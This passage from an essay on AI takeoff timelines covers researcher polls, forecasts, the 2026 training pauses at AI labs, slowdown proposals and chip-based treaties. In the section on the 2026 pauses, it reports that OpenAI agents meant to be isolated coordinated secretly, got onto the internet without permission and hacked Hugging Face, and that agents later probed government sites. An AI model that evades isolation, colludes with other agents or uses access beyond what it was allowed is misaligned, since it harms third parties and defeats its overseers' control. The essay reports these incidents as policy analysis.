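Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller poll, in which Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI and superintelligence separately in the first nine days of October 2026. 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Only 6 per cent thought superintelligence existed, and 13 per cent said it might take more than 25 years. If AGI arrived in 2021 or later, a thirty-year gap would put superintelligence in 2051 at the earliest, so anyone who expects such a gap should be among the 13 per cent. A thirty-year gap therefore seems to be a minority view, at least among those who expect superintelligence at all.

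Forecast dates on the website Metaculus are also close together. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a harder test that includes robotics, from about 1,900. The four-year gap is a rough guide at best, because the gap between two median dates need not equal the median gap, and both milestones come before superintelligence.

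The shortest recent estimate comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This holds only if the returns to research stay at the levels seen in past data, no other bottleneck appears, and developers go as fast as they can.

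### The pauses of 2026

Many of the model forecasts, including the one-year takeoff in AI 2027, share that last assumption. Developers, governments or voters could decide otherwise, and some developers did so for short periods in 2026.

The first cause was an accident in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking cyber-security tests in isolation from one another, but Chan and colleagues report that they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026), and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments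 for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Unlike the two-week pause in August, this one had no end date, although OpenAI alone would decide when the condition was met.

Others wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Sam Altman agreed with him about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also called for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't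 necessary, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

The American government has refused to impose a slowdown. President Trump said the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (listed in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026), which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could keep every promise in it and still train models as fast as before.

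The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents to build confidence between rivals. The agreement may be a first step towards limits on training, but it doesn't limit anything yet.

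### How much delay would thirty years take?

Whether an extra year or two is a lot depends on how long the transition would otherwise last. The next table uses four possible lengths, including the 12 and roughly 20 years suggested by the surveys.

| Length at full speed | With Amodei's extra year or two | Average speed that would stretch it to thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 to 3 years | One-thirtieth of full speed |
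| 5 years | 6 to 7 years | One-sixth |
| 12 years | 13 to 14 years | Two-fifths |
| 20 years | 21 to 22 years | Two-thirds |

If a takeoff would otherwise last a year, Amodei's proposal would double or triple the time people have to react, which could be extremely valuable. But even three years is 27 years short of the thirty-year claim, and companies would need about 700 two-week pauses like OpenAI's to make up the difference. If the transition would take 20 years anyway, moderate regulation might be enough to stretch it to thirty.

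A delay lengthens the Singularity only if it comes between the first stage and the last. A pause before human-level AI arrives postpones the start of the transition without lengthening it, and could even lead to the sudden catch-up that Christiano warned about.

A slowdown could also be selective. Chan and colleagues list tools that might slow work on stronger AI while medicine and manufacturing keep improving, which would fit the thirty-year sequence. Governments could pause particular research jobs in data centres and let other work continue. They could also use prizes, tax incentives or grants of computing power to steer AI towards neglected diseases.

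They also suggest limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given time. Suppose that superintelligence requires a thousand-fold improvement over the first AI that can do all AI research. A limit of one doubling a year would spread this over ten years, and a limit of 26 per cent a year would spread it over thirty. To enforce such a limit, regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't game, and the most important increase might be in something nobody had thought to measure.

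A thirty-year delay could also happen without anyone agreeing to it in advance. Governments might require developers to show that each generation of AI was safe before training the next. If there were ten generations and the safety work on each took three years, the process would take thirty years. But AI might speed up the safety work too.

### Why rivals might not wait

Clark thinks slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done elegantly. He points out that there is no coordinated global slowdown, and he expects AI systems that can design their own successors by the end of 2028. His own company, Anthropic, shows how hard it is to slow down alone. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February the company gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy,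 it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Each developer might prefer a general slowdown to a race. But a developer that slows down alone loses customers, investors and influence over what happens next, and may not make the world safer if a less careful rival takes its place. Governments face the same problem with more at stake. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten to act first to prevent that.

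The temptation to cheat would grow as AI became better at research. At today's pace, a country that secretly broke an agreement for six months would gain about six months of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, the same six months would bring five years' worth. An agreement that needed only loose enforcement in 2027 might therefore need very strict enforcement a few years later.

Support among researchers also falls short of what a slowdown of this size would need. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. In the latest edition, Portfolio reports, 34 per cent chose a slower pace and 34 per cent a faster one. The share choosing a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent since 2023. More recent polls found more support for slowing down. Almost 40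 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. However, "slower" could mean a delay of only a few months, while stretching a one-year takeoff to thirty years would mean giving up nearly all of the speed.

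Delay also does harm. If a treatment arrives in year fifteen instead of year five, people die who would have lived. Chan and colleagues add that badly written rules could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours. A restriction that lasted for decades would give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

### Chips, inspectors and treaties

The best case that a long delay is possible starts with hardware. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and only a few companies can make those chips or the EUV machines used to produce them. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use about as much electricity as a city. A few governments acting together could count new chips, inspect the places that use them and cut off the supply to anyone who refused. They couldn't control software alone this way, because a program can be copied across a border in seconds.

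Rivalry could even help produce an agreement. A government that fears a rival's intelligence explosion has a reason to accept limits on its own, if it can be sure the rival is keeping to them too. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the tools for verifying this before they need them. The first obstacle may be inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues expect competition and the risk to their reputations to make individual developers reluctant to reveal how far they have automated their research, unless the industry or a government coordinates the reporting.

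International limits can last for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, though India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested bombs since then. A limit on computing power could become harder to enforce over time, because the amount needed for a given result has been falling much faster than the difficulty of enriching uranium. If it kept falling 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's estimate of the recent rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about ten after ten years. Even if it fell just 1.2-fold a year, the model would need only about 420 chips after thirty years, and inspectors would have much more trouble finding those than 100,000.

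Controlling chips could therefore plausibly extend the interval by several years, perhaps a decade. To last thirty years, an agreement would probably also have to restrict research on more efficient algorithms, which people can do with little equipment and publish anonymously. It would have to survive at least seven American presidential elections and any changes of leadership in China. The authorised AI systems might make enforcement cheaper over time by watching for secret training runs, but people would have to trust them with one of the most important jobs in the world.

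*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update in which the AI Futures Project states in the title that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that is right, governments have about a year to prepare any agreement they want in place when it starts.
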